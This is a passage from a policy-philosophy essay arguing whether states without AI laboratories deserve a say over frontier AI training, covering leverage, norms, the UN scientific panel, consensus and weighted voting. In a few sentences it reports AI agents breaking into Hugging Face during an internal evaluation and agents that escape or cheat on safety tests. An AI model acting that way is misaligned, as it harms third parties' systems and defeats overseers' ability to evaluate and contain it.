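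Kratsios was repeating settled policy. In June a senior State Department official had told a summit of American partners that governments should see AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration rejected a global framework at the same summit.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much more like Mottley. He told the Council that AI belongs to all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and he repeated the point about the UN in November (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). In a September 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further, declaring that all countries,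 whatever their size or wealth, are entitled to "contribute to the decision making" on an equal footing.

However, Fu did not offer to notify foreign governments of Chinese training runs or let them object. He spoke mainly for countries that want to buy or develop AI, and defended their right to choose products without picking a side. China also gains from praising a forum where its rival is often isolated. A small state can still quote China's words back to it, but so far those words have been about UN discussions rather than the models Chinese companies train.

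The United States and China dealt with each other when they wanted to manage a shared danger. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that same week and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two official announcements, neither of which mentions any other country.

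Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. An AI agent's intrusion into Australian health statistics might not qualify, and if it did, the alert would go to Beijing rather than Canberra.

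Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. Other governments had no part in that agreement and have no published text of it to read.

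Depending on another country's AI models makes it harder for a state to protest. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. The European AI Forum, an industry group, describes an American export-control order that made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government whose hospitals run on such a model would hesitate to criticise the country that can switch it off.

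All this is strong evidence that developer states can ignore everyone else, and that the United States often intends to. But the June shutdown shows that a government can stop a frontier model when it wants to, so the practical problem for outsiders is giving it a reason to do so.

### Data centres, open models and coalitions

Some outsiders may have more power than they seem to. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, challenged the assumption that countries in the global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter for four reasons:

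- Companies might train powerful models on supercomputers or in data centres there.
- Developers use human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers, and some of these countries are attractive places to hire the raters.
- Programmers there can alter open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Their governments have long influenced how countries write and use international rules.

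Limiting catastrophic AI risk depends largely on the countries with the weakest rules. If a company can escape a rule on dangerous training by moving to a country that lacks it, the rule cannot work without that country's cooperation.

The argument about computing power is weaker now than when it was made. When Abungu and colleagues were writing, India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. But the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share at 5%. All other countries combined have roughly 5%.

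Foreign data centres are a more realistic source of leverage. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi. A host government could refuse to supply electricity until the company let inspectors in. However, most of the advanced chips in such centres are American designs, and Washington can block their export. The host is therefore bargaining with a government that can withhold the chips and a company that can probably find another site.

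Supplying human feedback gives even less leverage. Developers now train models largely on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that runs correctly, and also use other models as judges. If raters in Nairobi went on strike for safer AI, a company could move most of their work to another country.

The point about open models has held up best. A Kenyan university can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. Developer states also have a reason to want Kenya to police misuse, because that misuse could harm people in their own countries. But this gives Kenya influence only over the use of existing models, and doesn't let it examine a model that a company is still training in secret.

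Abungu and colleagues cite the dispute over patents and public health as an example of the power of coalitions. In 2001 developing countries got the World Trade Organization to declare that its patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They had a persuasive case, because millions of people with HIV could not afford drugs that cost more than $10,000 a year. They also had an alternative supplier, the Indian manufacturer Cipla, which had offered a combination of the drugs for $350 a year that February. Without Indian manufacturers, the same arguments would probably have achieved much less.

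Middle-sized countries could try to create such an alternative in AI. Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal for "bridge powers" to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data and build competitive models together. A partnership that succeeded would no longer be easy to ignore. But it would also be another frontier developer exposing everyone else to risk, and Barbados would have the same complaint against it unless it gave outsiders a voice from the start.

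The United States and China also compete for partners. In July 2026 Xi promised more AI cooperation with regional groups in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world, according to Fortune (2026), while Washington was also recruiting partners. A government can use this competition to bargain, but it will more easily win cheap access than safer training, because a supplier can cut its prices much more readily than it can slow down its research.

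### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Two days before the Security Council met, Finland and Norway tried to build a coalition for safety. In their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, they ask for tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work on a possible international institution. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, the Norwegian government counted 22 leaders who supported the call at its launch.

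These demands depend less on American consent than they seem to, because countries that build no models can still have power as a group of customers. They could agree to buy only models that an independent body had tested, and share the cost of the testing. A company might reasonably give up the Norwegian market rather than open its laboratory, but it would be much less willing to give up all of Europe. The EU already imposes safety duties on companies that sell the most capable models there.

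Testing before deployment would protect Norwegians from a dangerous product, but it would come too late to protect them from dangerous research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation, before any launch that a customer could have refused. A stronger version of the call would make market access depend on how a company trains and contains its models, including those it never sells. That would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to see inside the company, but a large enough group of customers could demand it.

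### Cobalt and rare earths

South Africa's foreign minister tied Africa's claim to a voice to the continent's minerals, and Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Minerals could give states more direct leverage, because developers can't train models without hardware. A country that supplies an irreplaceable material can ask for safety inspections in return.

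China has shown that mineral controls can work. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating over supplies at the September summit. The United States, which won't accept global governance of AI, was asking China for an adequate supply of these metals.

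Congo is in a weaker position. It mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after it stopped exports in 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, and chips need very little of it. A cobalt embargo would hurt electric car makers long before it delayed a training run. Chinese companies also own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the ore.

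China's advantage in rare earths comes mostly from its refineries, because other countries have the ore too. This is why South Africa's minister asked for more "beneficiation", which means processing minerals where they are mined. If African countries did that, they could gain real bargaining power in ten or twenty years. They could use it for AI safety, but a government with urgent needs at home might well use it to get jobs, higher prices or lower tariffs instead.

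Leverage therefore answers the objection only in part. Not every state outside the frontier is powerless, since customers, hosts and some suppliers can exert pressure. But Barbados is not a significant customer, host or supplier, so it depends on other states to include its demands in their own.

### A ban that the nuclear powers boycotted

States can also set standards for things they can't control. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

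The treaty came into force in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by the end of 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons. By the most obvious measure it has failed, since no government has given up a warhead because of it. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Supporters wanted to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties had done with chemical weapons and landmines, and never expected quick disarmament. There is some evidence of small effects. In January 2018 the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, decided to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including internationally. The treaty's scientific advisers recommended a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war, and the General Assembly ordered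 one in 2024, although Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

Research on public opinion is less encouraging, since a popular norm can still lose to an alliance or to officials who argue against it. In a survey by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted Japan to join the treaty, but Japan relies on American nuclear protection and has stayed out. In an American experiment, the same researchers found that support for the treaty fell when people read the kind of arguments their government makes against it.

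There is reason to expect more from a norm on frontier AI, because private companies build the systems, and their customers, investors and staff can leave. The companies' leaders also publicly ask for outside control, and outsiders can quote those statements back at the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone.

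Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the same meeting, disputed the companies' claim that they can't slow down because their rivals won't. He called the race a choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is surely right that each company could stop. It is harder to say whether they could all stop together, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

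The reply from norms is weaker because norms take time to form. The ban treaty took more than three years to come into force, and for a long time the island states' gains on climate were mainly in wording. A norm that makes reckless AI training shameful in 2040 would be worth having, but a catastrophe could happen before then. Norms therefore give small states a reason to speak now, but little protection from decisions companies are already making.

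### Forty scientists

Part of the objection is that a delegate who doesn't understand a safety report can't tell whether an answer to her question is any good. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to help with this. It has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not for their governments, and no more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

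The panel assesses existing research and publishes an annual summary for the Global Dialogue, as well as shorter briefs. The General Assembly said its work should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. So the panel can explain how AI agents escape from tests, but it leaves governments to decide what companies should do about it.

The panel has already been useful. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, as the General Assembly met in September, the panel published a brief explaining how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A delegate from a country with no AI researchers could read the brief and ask what would prevent another such attack. Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, then raised the matter with the Security Council. Barbados offered to host the panel's second meeting in person, which would let Barbadian officials question the experts directly.

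This knowledge is general, though, and a decision about a training run requires knowledge of a particular model. The panel can tell Barbados that agents sometimes cheat on safety tests, but not whether the model a Californian company plans to train next spring will do so, because it has no power to enter a laboratory or demand documents. It depends largely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish.

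AI differs from the climate in this respect. Scientists can measure the air above Hawaii without an oil company's cooperation, so small states could rely on evidence that polluters didn't control. Most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it. Outsiders could study the trail left by the Hugging Face attack only because the attack reached someone else's computers. Hugging Face's investigation counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

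Barbados would need help from people with access, whom it could share with other countries. When several governments set up a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, Kenya joined as a founding member alongside the United States, Britain and Japan. A Caribbean institute could join a similar network and send a few specialists to joint tests. They would not match a company's own researchers, but they might notice that a test had left something out, such as whether the model gives dangerous help when someone asks in Haitian Creole.

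The panel therefore weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. The panel can equip a delegate to debate the risks of AI, but not to challenge a particular company's claim that its next model is safe.

### A hearing that will not change the result

The replies so far all depend on a voice having some effect. But people may have a right to a hearing even when it will change nothing. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that schools had wronged two Chicago pupils by suspending them without a proper hearing, even if both deserved their suspensions. Someone facing punishment has her own view of the matter, and those punishing her shouldn't treat her as an object to be moved out of the way.

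The same case gives the sceptic an argument. The court recognised the pupils' right, but held that those who had deserved their suspensions and could prove no other injury should get no more than one dollar. If respect is all that Barbadians can claim, a developer state might think it had met its obligation by letting their ambassador speak for ten minutes.

People seem to value being heard even when it doesn't change the result. In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target set by an experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who gave their opinion too late to affect it thought the procedure fairer than did those who never spoke, though less fair than did those who spoke beforehand.

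However, a government could make people feel respected without respecting them, by holding pleasant hearings and then ignoring what they say. Other experiments have found that inviting people to speak can leave them angrier than not inviting them if they suspect that nobody is really listening.

A hearing that doesn't change the result still shows respect if the officials considered Barbados's objection and found their own reasons better. If they decided beforehand that nothing Barbados said would matter, the hearing is closer to an insult. The written reply matters because these two cases can look alike from outside. An official who has to answer a specific objection in public must either give a reason or show that she has none.

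Officials are also poor judges of when a hearing would be pointless. The English judge Robert Megarry warned in a 1969 judgment that many legal cases that seemed open-and-shut had turned out not to be. His warning applies strongly to frontier AI, where developers keep being surprised. An American official who is certain that a country without an AI laboratory has nothing useful to tell her has probably not asked what would happen there if the payment systems failed for a month.

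The argument from respect is strongest when a decision could kill people who have no say in it. If a company is going to put a fisherman's life at risk, it should at least have to tell him why. But respect isn't enough, because he would surely care more about whether the company trained its models safely than whether it treated him politely.

### What it takes to use a voice

The objection can lead to two conclusions, which people who make it often confuse. One is that a voice without power is worthless, so there is no point in giving Barbados one. The other is that a voice is worth too little without the means to use it, so Barbados has a claim to both.

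The evidence doesn't support the first conclusion. A state with no laboratory can still join a group of customers, help establish a norm, question a weak safety report or demand a public reason. Each of these has some effect, though less than its supporters hope. Even if they had none, the argument from respect would remain.

The second conclusion is much stronger. When a defendant doesn't speak the court's language, the court provides an interpreter rather than trying her in her absence, because a trial she can't follow doesn't give her a hearing. A state's voice likewise includes a right to be informed, which isn't met by sending 300 pages of test results to a ministry where nobody can understand them.

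The interpreter also shows where the claim stops. The court doesn't have to give the defendant a law degree or a seat beside the judge. Similarly, Barbados can claim what it needs to understand a danger and respond to it, but the right to a voice doesn't entitle it to a laboratory that could train frontier models. For a planned training run, the means would look roughly like this:

| What Barbados must be able to do | What it needs | Who could provide it |
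|---|---|---|
| Learn about the plan in time | Notice and a safety assessment | The developer state |
| Understand the assessment | A few specialists of its own, and general guidance | Barbados, with outside money, and the Scientific Panel |
| Check the company's main claims | Test results from people with access to the model | A shared testing institute |
| Know what a failure would do at home | A study of its hospitals, ports and payment systems | Barbados, with its neighbours |
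| Make its objection count | A public reply, and allies who could refuse to buy | The developer state and other governments |

Most of this would cost little. If 150 states each employed three specialists at $150,000 a year, and all of them shared a testing institute with 200 experts at $500,000 each, the total would be about $168 million a year. The largest AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, so a levy of a tenth of one per cent on that spending would cover it. The companies and their governments should pay most of this, since they create the danger and hold the information.

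Separating the two conclusions also helps to sort the demands that governments call capacity-building. Money for specialists and testing is part of having a voice on catastrophic risk, but money for a national chatbot or a data centre is not. Such funding might even weaken a state's voice if the state then depends on the company it is supposed to question.

The last row of the table is the hardest to provide, because money can't buy it. A well-informed Barbados could prove that a safety plan was defective, and the training could still go ahead. Its best chance would be to give the proof to someone the company can't ignore, such as a large group of customers, an American court or American voters. Those voters face the same danger and may not have heard about the defect from their own government.

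## The objection that inclusion lets states with little stake obstruct

Someone may think that a small state's voice is merely symbolic and also that it is dangerous. Under a consensus rule both can be true, because a state with too little influence to start an agreement can still block one. If all 193 members of the UN had to agree on a treaty about frontier AI, a government with no AI companies could delay it for years while companies elsewhere went on training models.

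This objection combines the claim that many states have little stake in frontier AI with the claim that including them lets them block rules that others need. Either could be true without the other, because states with a great deal at stake can also block a treaty, and those with little at stake can take part in negotiations without objecting.

### Three measures of stake

A rule on frontier AI can affect a country in at least three ways. If the rule is too weak, people there may die in a catastrophe. If it is too strict, they may miss out on medicines, services and income. Someone also has to pay for compliance.

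Suppose governments are considering a treaty that would pause the training of AI systems above some level of capability for two years and send inspectors into large data centres. Imagine three countries: a developer state, a host state that has built much of its economy around data centres for foreign companies, and a low-income state with neither AI laboratories nor data centres. Assume inspections, idle machines and lost contracts would cost the developer state $200 billion a year out of a national income of $30 trillion, the host state $10 billion out of $500 billion, and the low-income state $10 million out of $20 billion.

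| Measure of stake | Developer state | Host state | Low-income state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: each person's risk in a catastrophe short of extinction | Third | Second | First |
| Benefits forgone: income its people would have earned from better AI | First | Second | Third |
| Cost of compliance: share of national income | Second (0.7%) | First (2%) | Third (0.05%) |

Each country ranks first on one measure, but the rankings depend partly on how each measure is calculated. All countries would be equally exposed to extinction. The developer state pays by far the most in dollars to comply, but not the most as a share of its income. If benefits forgone were counted in lives instead of income, the low-income state might well rank first, because an AI system that diagnoses diseases helps most where there is no doctor.

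The objection is that states with little to lose if an agreement fails may obstruct it. When a safety agreement fails, countries lose protection, and a low-income state has at least as much of that to lose as any other. People who say that a country such as Barbados has little stake are usually thinking of investment or compliance costs, but tenants have a stake in fire regulations even if the landlord pays for the sprinklers. Low compliance costs mean that a state has little to lose if the agreement succeeds, which is a reason to expect it to sign.

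A government that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will care mostly about AI's benefits, and it may oppose the treaty for that reason. But it would then be acting on a large stake in those benefits, not a small one.

### Influence in proportion to stake

Even if every country has a serious stake, some may have more at stake than others, and perhaps they should have more influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power in any decision "should be proportional to individual stakes". They define a person's stake as how differently the available options would affect her interests, judged by how well her life goes and not just by money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase her stake in it. They treat one person, one vote as a special case of this principle, suited to national elections because citizens have roughly similar stakes in them.

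Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the attraction of weighting votes by stake with three voters and three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different voter. To put numbers on their example, suppose that each proposal would give one voter 10 units of benefit and take 2 units from each of the others. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one and nobody gains anything. If votes are weighted by stake, every proposal passes by 10 to 4, and each voter ends up with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 units.

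Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote for their own interests, and each vote is weighted in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, the option with the greatest total benefit always wins. The weights can also give extra importance to people who are badly off.

Supporters of weighted votes disagree about how to set the weights. Suppose a decision on AI training matters 3 units to a programmer in the developer state, 3 to an electrician in the host state and 6 to a farmer in the low-income state. The three methods that Angell and Huseby compare could give these shares of influence:

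| How to set the weights | Programmer | Electrician | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By stake in this decision alone | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The same total for everyone, to spread over all the decisions that affect them | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| By stake, with extra weight for the worse off | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed giving everyone the same total number of votes. The figures for their method are based on 12 votes per person, but the farmer has to divide his equally among four decisions while the others divide theirs between two. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour giving extra weight to the worse off, and the farmer's stake counts one and a half times in the figures for their method.

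Angell and Huseby prefer to count only a person's stake in the decision at hand, since they think the point of having a say is to control one's own life. Giving everyone the same total number of votes across decisions seems unfair to them, because someone whom many decisions affect has to spread her votes thinly. This describes people in poor countries fairly well, since foreign lenders, buyers and emissions all affect them. Angell and Huseby also object to extra weight for the worse off, because it can give more influence to a poorer person whom a decision barely affects than to a richer one whose whole future depends on it. This objection seems right for decisions about catastrophic risk. A farmer's poverty matters there mainly because it makes him more likely to die, and his stake already includes that risk.

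None of these methods would exclude the farmer, and even the least favourable gives him a fifth of the influence. But the theory counts against giving every state an equal veto, because a veto carries the same power whatever its holder has at stake.

It would be much harder to turn the theory into a voting system. Lagerspetz points out that governments once weighted votes by stake to keep the rich in charge. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter could have from 1 to 100 votes depending on the taxes he paid, on the grounds that people with more property had more at stake in public decisions. Lagerspetz's deeper objection is that nobody can assign the weights until people agree on whom a decision affects, how much, and how to balance their interests fairly, which are the things they disagree about in politics. An American delegate would probably measure stake by investment and a Barbadian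 one by expected deaths per person, so the choice of measure would largely decide the result.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that the principle is a guideline and not an exact formula, but it can still rule out some claims. They deny, for example, that technical expertise entitles anyone to more votes, because an expert doesn't necessarily understand other people's interests or care about them. The expert should have to persuade the others. By the same reasoning, a developer state's better understanding of the models doesn't entitle it to a larger share of the vote, though it can reasonably expect a careful hearing when it explains them.

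### No stake, no say

If people should have influence in proportion to their stake, those with no stake should have none. Rubenstein calls this the principle's "exclusive face" in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*. It gives people grounds to object to outsiders who meddle in decisions that don't affect them. She applies it to large Western charities such as Oxfam, which influence policy in countries whose problems their staff and donors mostly don't share.

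For catastrophic AI risk, this reverse principle excludes hardly any states, since a catastrophe could reach nearly all of them. It would count more heavily against some of the thousand or so organisations that attended the first Global Dialogue. A foundation is not itself at risk, so it has a claim to influence only if it legitimately represents people who are. The principle also applies to developer states, which have little claim to a say in how Kenyan clinics use an existing model.

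Rubenstein thinks it would be too simple to exclude everyone who is unaffected. Some outsiders may have a duty to get involved because they helped cause a problem, profited from it, or have skills that people need. Powerful outsiders, however, can hardly get involved without gaining influence. She would therefore make them accountable to groups that the problem affects, which are themselves accountable to their members. An American laboratory that helped Barbados test a model could follow this advice by letting Barbadians choose the tests and assess its work.

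### The party that can walk away

Proportional influence is also the reverse of what usually happens in negotiations. Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, measures a party's stake mainly by how badly off it would be without an agreement. The average Bangladeshi has much more at stake in climate talks than the average American, so, leaving aside the size of the two populations, Bangladesh should have more say over the terms. But the party that would suffer less without an agreement usually has more bargaining power, because it can more easily walk away. Christiano compares this with Marx's account of wages, in which a worker who needs a job to eat negotiates with an employer who can hire someone else.

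The fear that parties with little to lose will obstruct has some truth to it, but in talks on frontier AI, the party that can most easily walk away is a developer state. A catastrophe would kill its people too, but they would also get most of the income from continued training, and their government can impose its own safety rules on its companies with or without a treaty. Barbados would not get most of that income and cannot impose safety rules on those companies.

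### Why consensus is fragile

A consensus rule is fragile in a large group, regardless of what its members have at stake. If 193 states decide independently and each is 99% likely to accept a text, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 14%. That chance rises to 82% if each state is 99.9% likely to accept, but few governments are that predictable. A two-thirds majority is far easier to get. Even if each state were only 75% likely to accept, the chance that at least 129 of the 193 would do so is more than 99%, while unanimity would be practically impossible.

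The calculation overstates the problem by assuming that governments decide independently. They follow allies and regional groups, and a small state rarely wants to be the only one objecting. If the 193 states voted as ten solid blocs, each 99% likely to accept, the text would pass about 90% of the time. But the calculation also understates the problem, because a consensus rule can do a great deal of harm without any formal objection. Negotiators know that any state can block a text, so they weaken it until none wants to.

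This arithmetic is an argument for smaller talks. Ten states that each accept with probability 0.99 will all agree about 90% of the time. If one of the ten is a developer state that is only 50% likely to accept, the chance of agreement falls to about 46%. Excluding the other 183 countries still helps, since including them would lower the chance to about 7%. But the state most likely to refuse is still in the talks, and no useful treaty could leave it out.

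### Who has blocked agreements

The record of actual talks is a better guide than made-up probabilities to which states are likely to obstruct.

| Talks | What failed | Who objected | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2009 | Formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord | Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others | For Tuvalu, most of its land |
| Conference on Disarmament, since 2009 | Talks on ending production of material for nuclear weapons | Pakistan | Its nuclear balance with India |
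| Plastics, 2024 and 2025 | A treaty with limits on production | Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers | Sales of oil and petrochemicals |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | A mandate to negotiate binding rules | Russia, and by activists' account the United States | Freedom to develop the weapons |

Nearly all of these states had a large stake in opposing the proposal. Pakistan, for instance, argues that a ban on producing more fissile material would make India's larger stock permanent. Pakistan's government considers this a matter of national survival, even if one thinks it a poor reason to block a body of 65 countries.

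The autonomous weapons talks are the most recent case and the closest to AI safety. They took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries, none of them a leading military power, proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control. On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed instead to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Most governments wanted to go further. In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

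Responsibility is harder to assign in the climate talks. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia kept the parties from adopting a voting rule in the 1990s, so they still decide by consensus. At the November 2026 summit in Antalya, the parties could not agree on the main political text, or even on an agenda item about how they make decisions. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. They wrote for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Das (2026) describes wider rifts over fossil fuels, finance and equity in *COP31 ends with no major deal*. On either account, the parties that held out had much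 at stake.

States with little stake in a decision do sometimes obstruct it to get something they want on another subject. In September 2020 Cyprus, which had no serious quarrel with Belarus, held up European Union sanctions on it until the other members took a firmer line on Turkey's search for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. Such cases are probably more common than the public record suggests, because other governments often concede quietly before anyone has to object. But the most damaging failures seem to come from states with strong interests of their own.

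The UN has already had one test of this objection on AI, when the United States and Paraguay voted against the members of its Scientific Panel. Under a consensus rule, those two votes would have left the panel without members, and the state chiefly responsible would have been the United States, which has the world's most advanced AI industry.

### Nigeria, Argentina and Pakistan

Countries at risk from frontier AI disagree on how to respond. In September 2026, several governments spoke against treating AI mainly as a danger, and Jahangir and Hendrix quote three of them.

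Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly that his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but also listed what it could do for healthcare, education and farming. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, went further, promising not to regulate in advance and offering tax incentives and limited liability to companies that run AI agents. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took a middle position. He said his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI (to slow the development of more capable models), but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

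None of these countries has little at stake. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and far too few doctors. If better AI would save many lives there, a long pause would also lead to deaths, and a Nigerian minister who ignored that would be failing the country's people. Argentina hopes to become a host state, and in 2025 OpenAI and an energy company announced plans for a data centre there that could cost up to $25 billion.

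Their citizens may disagree with them. A Nigerian mother can be excited about an AI tutor for her children and still want AI laboratories inspected.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, including those who oppose more caution. A government that argues against safety rules because it thinks the benefits outweigh the danger is therefore using the voice the principle gives it, not obstructing. If the organisers of a conference admitted Norway because it favours controls and excluded Nigeria because it doesn't, they would be deciding the outcome through their choice of participants.

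Dar's warning could also help treaty writers design a better rule. Pacing could mean a ceiling on the capability of any system trained, or a licence that in practice only a few rich companies could obtain. A ceiling would give Pakistan time to catch up with the leaders, whereas a licence could keep it behind them permanently, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and was meant to keep all others from acquiring nuclear weapons. A treaty writer who wanted safety without gatekeeping could choose the ceiling and guarantee access to models that inspectors had found safe. That might win Pakistan's support without weakening the limit.

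But other countries also bear the consequences of Nigeria's and Argentina's choices. If Argentina let companies run dangerous agents with limited liability, those agents could hack a hospital in Chile, and Chileans would have the same complaint against Argentina that Barbadians have against the United States. Argentina may therefore argue for loose rules, but it has no right to impose them on its neighbours by blocking a protective treaty.

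### A voice without a veto

The simplest reply to the objection is to give every state a voice but no veto. Barbados would receive notice, make its case and get an answer, and the others could then go ahead without its agreement. Mottley's argument requires no more than this. The main drawback is delay, which a common deadline can limit. Bracton's medieval rule would also limit delay, since a party that ignored its summons couldn't stop the case.

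Giving up the veto also disadvantages the most exposed countries. Tuvalu's refusal in 2009 at least denied formal approval to an agreement that it thought would lead to the loss of its land. Without that power, a state that could lose everything has to rely on others to listen. This is a reason to let such a state start an independent review of dangerous AI training. A veto over safety treaties would not help it, because blocking a treaty leaves its people exposed.

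Majority decision has overcome obstruction before. In 1996 India blocked a ban on nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2010 the Mexican chair of the climate talks declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection, on the grounds that consensus did not give any one country a veto. States with little interest in a question can also abstain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that when enough of an indifferent majority abstains, a minority with high stakes can win even though every vote counts the same.

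However, a majority can't make the states that matter most take part. The test ban is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India. It has probably helped discourage testing, since only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. A treaty on AI training adopted over American opposition might have a similar effect. Others could cite it as a standard, but it would not stop a company in California from training a model that the treaty prohibited.

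Majorities can also include states that have almost nothing at stake. In 2006 the International Whaling Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that its ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Mali and Mongolia, which have no coast, voted for the declaration. Critics accused Japan of buying votes with aid, which Japan denied. The ban survived because lifting it required three-quarters of the votes. A developer state could try to recruit votes for looser AI rules in the same way, so any body that votes on acceptable risk should require a large majority to raise the limit.

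### Bargaining in bad faith

A state that abuses its say might also lose some of it. The Lake Lanoux ruling required the state planning a project to consult in good faith, and the same standard could reasonably apply to states that object to one.

Not every hard bargain is made in bad faith. The EU's threat to leave the Antalya talks, if Chatterjee and Kung describe it correctly, concerned the subject of the talks. Trading one issue for another isn't always wrong. If Nigeria agreed to support inspections in return for cheap access to medical AI, it would be asking for a fairer share of the benefits for people who bear the risk. Cyprus's tactic is harder to defend when lives depend on the agreement. A government that blocked a treaty on dangerous AI training to win a fishing dispute would be using everyone else's safety as leverage. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the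 principle must exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, and an interest in exploiting other people's danger seems to be offensive too.

Deciding which governments are acting in bad faith is difficult, because a majority will be tempted to accuse any stubborn opponent of it. A fair test would depend on how a government behaves, not on which side it takes. The other states could ask it to give a reason connected with the proposal and to name a change that would satisfy it. If it does neither, or raises a new objection each time the others meet the last one, they have good grounds to stop waiting for it.

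A state that obstructs should lose any power to delay, such as the right to start a review, but keep its right to be heard. Its people face the same danger as before, and they didn't choose their ambassador's tactics. The rule would also have to cover developer states. If the United States rejected every proposed limit without suggesting another, the other states could adopt a text without it and make access to their markets depend on compliance.
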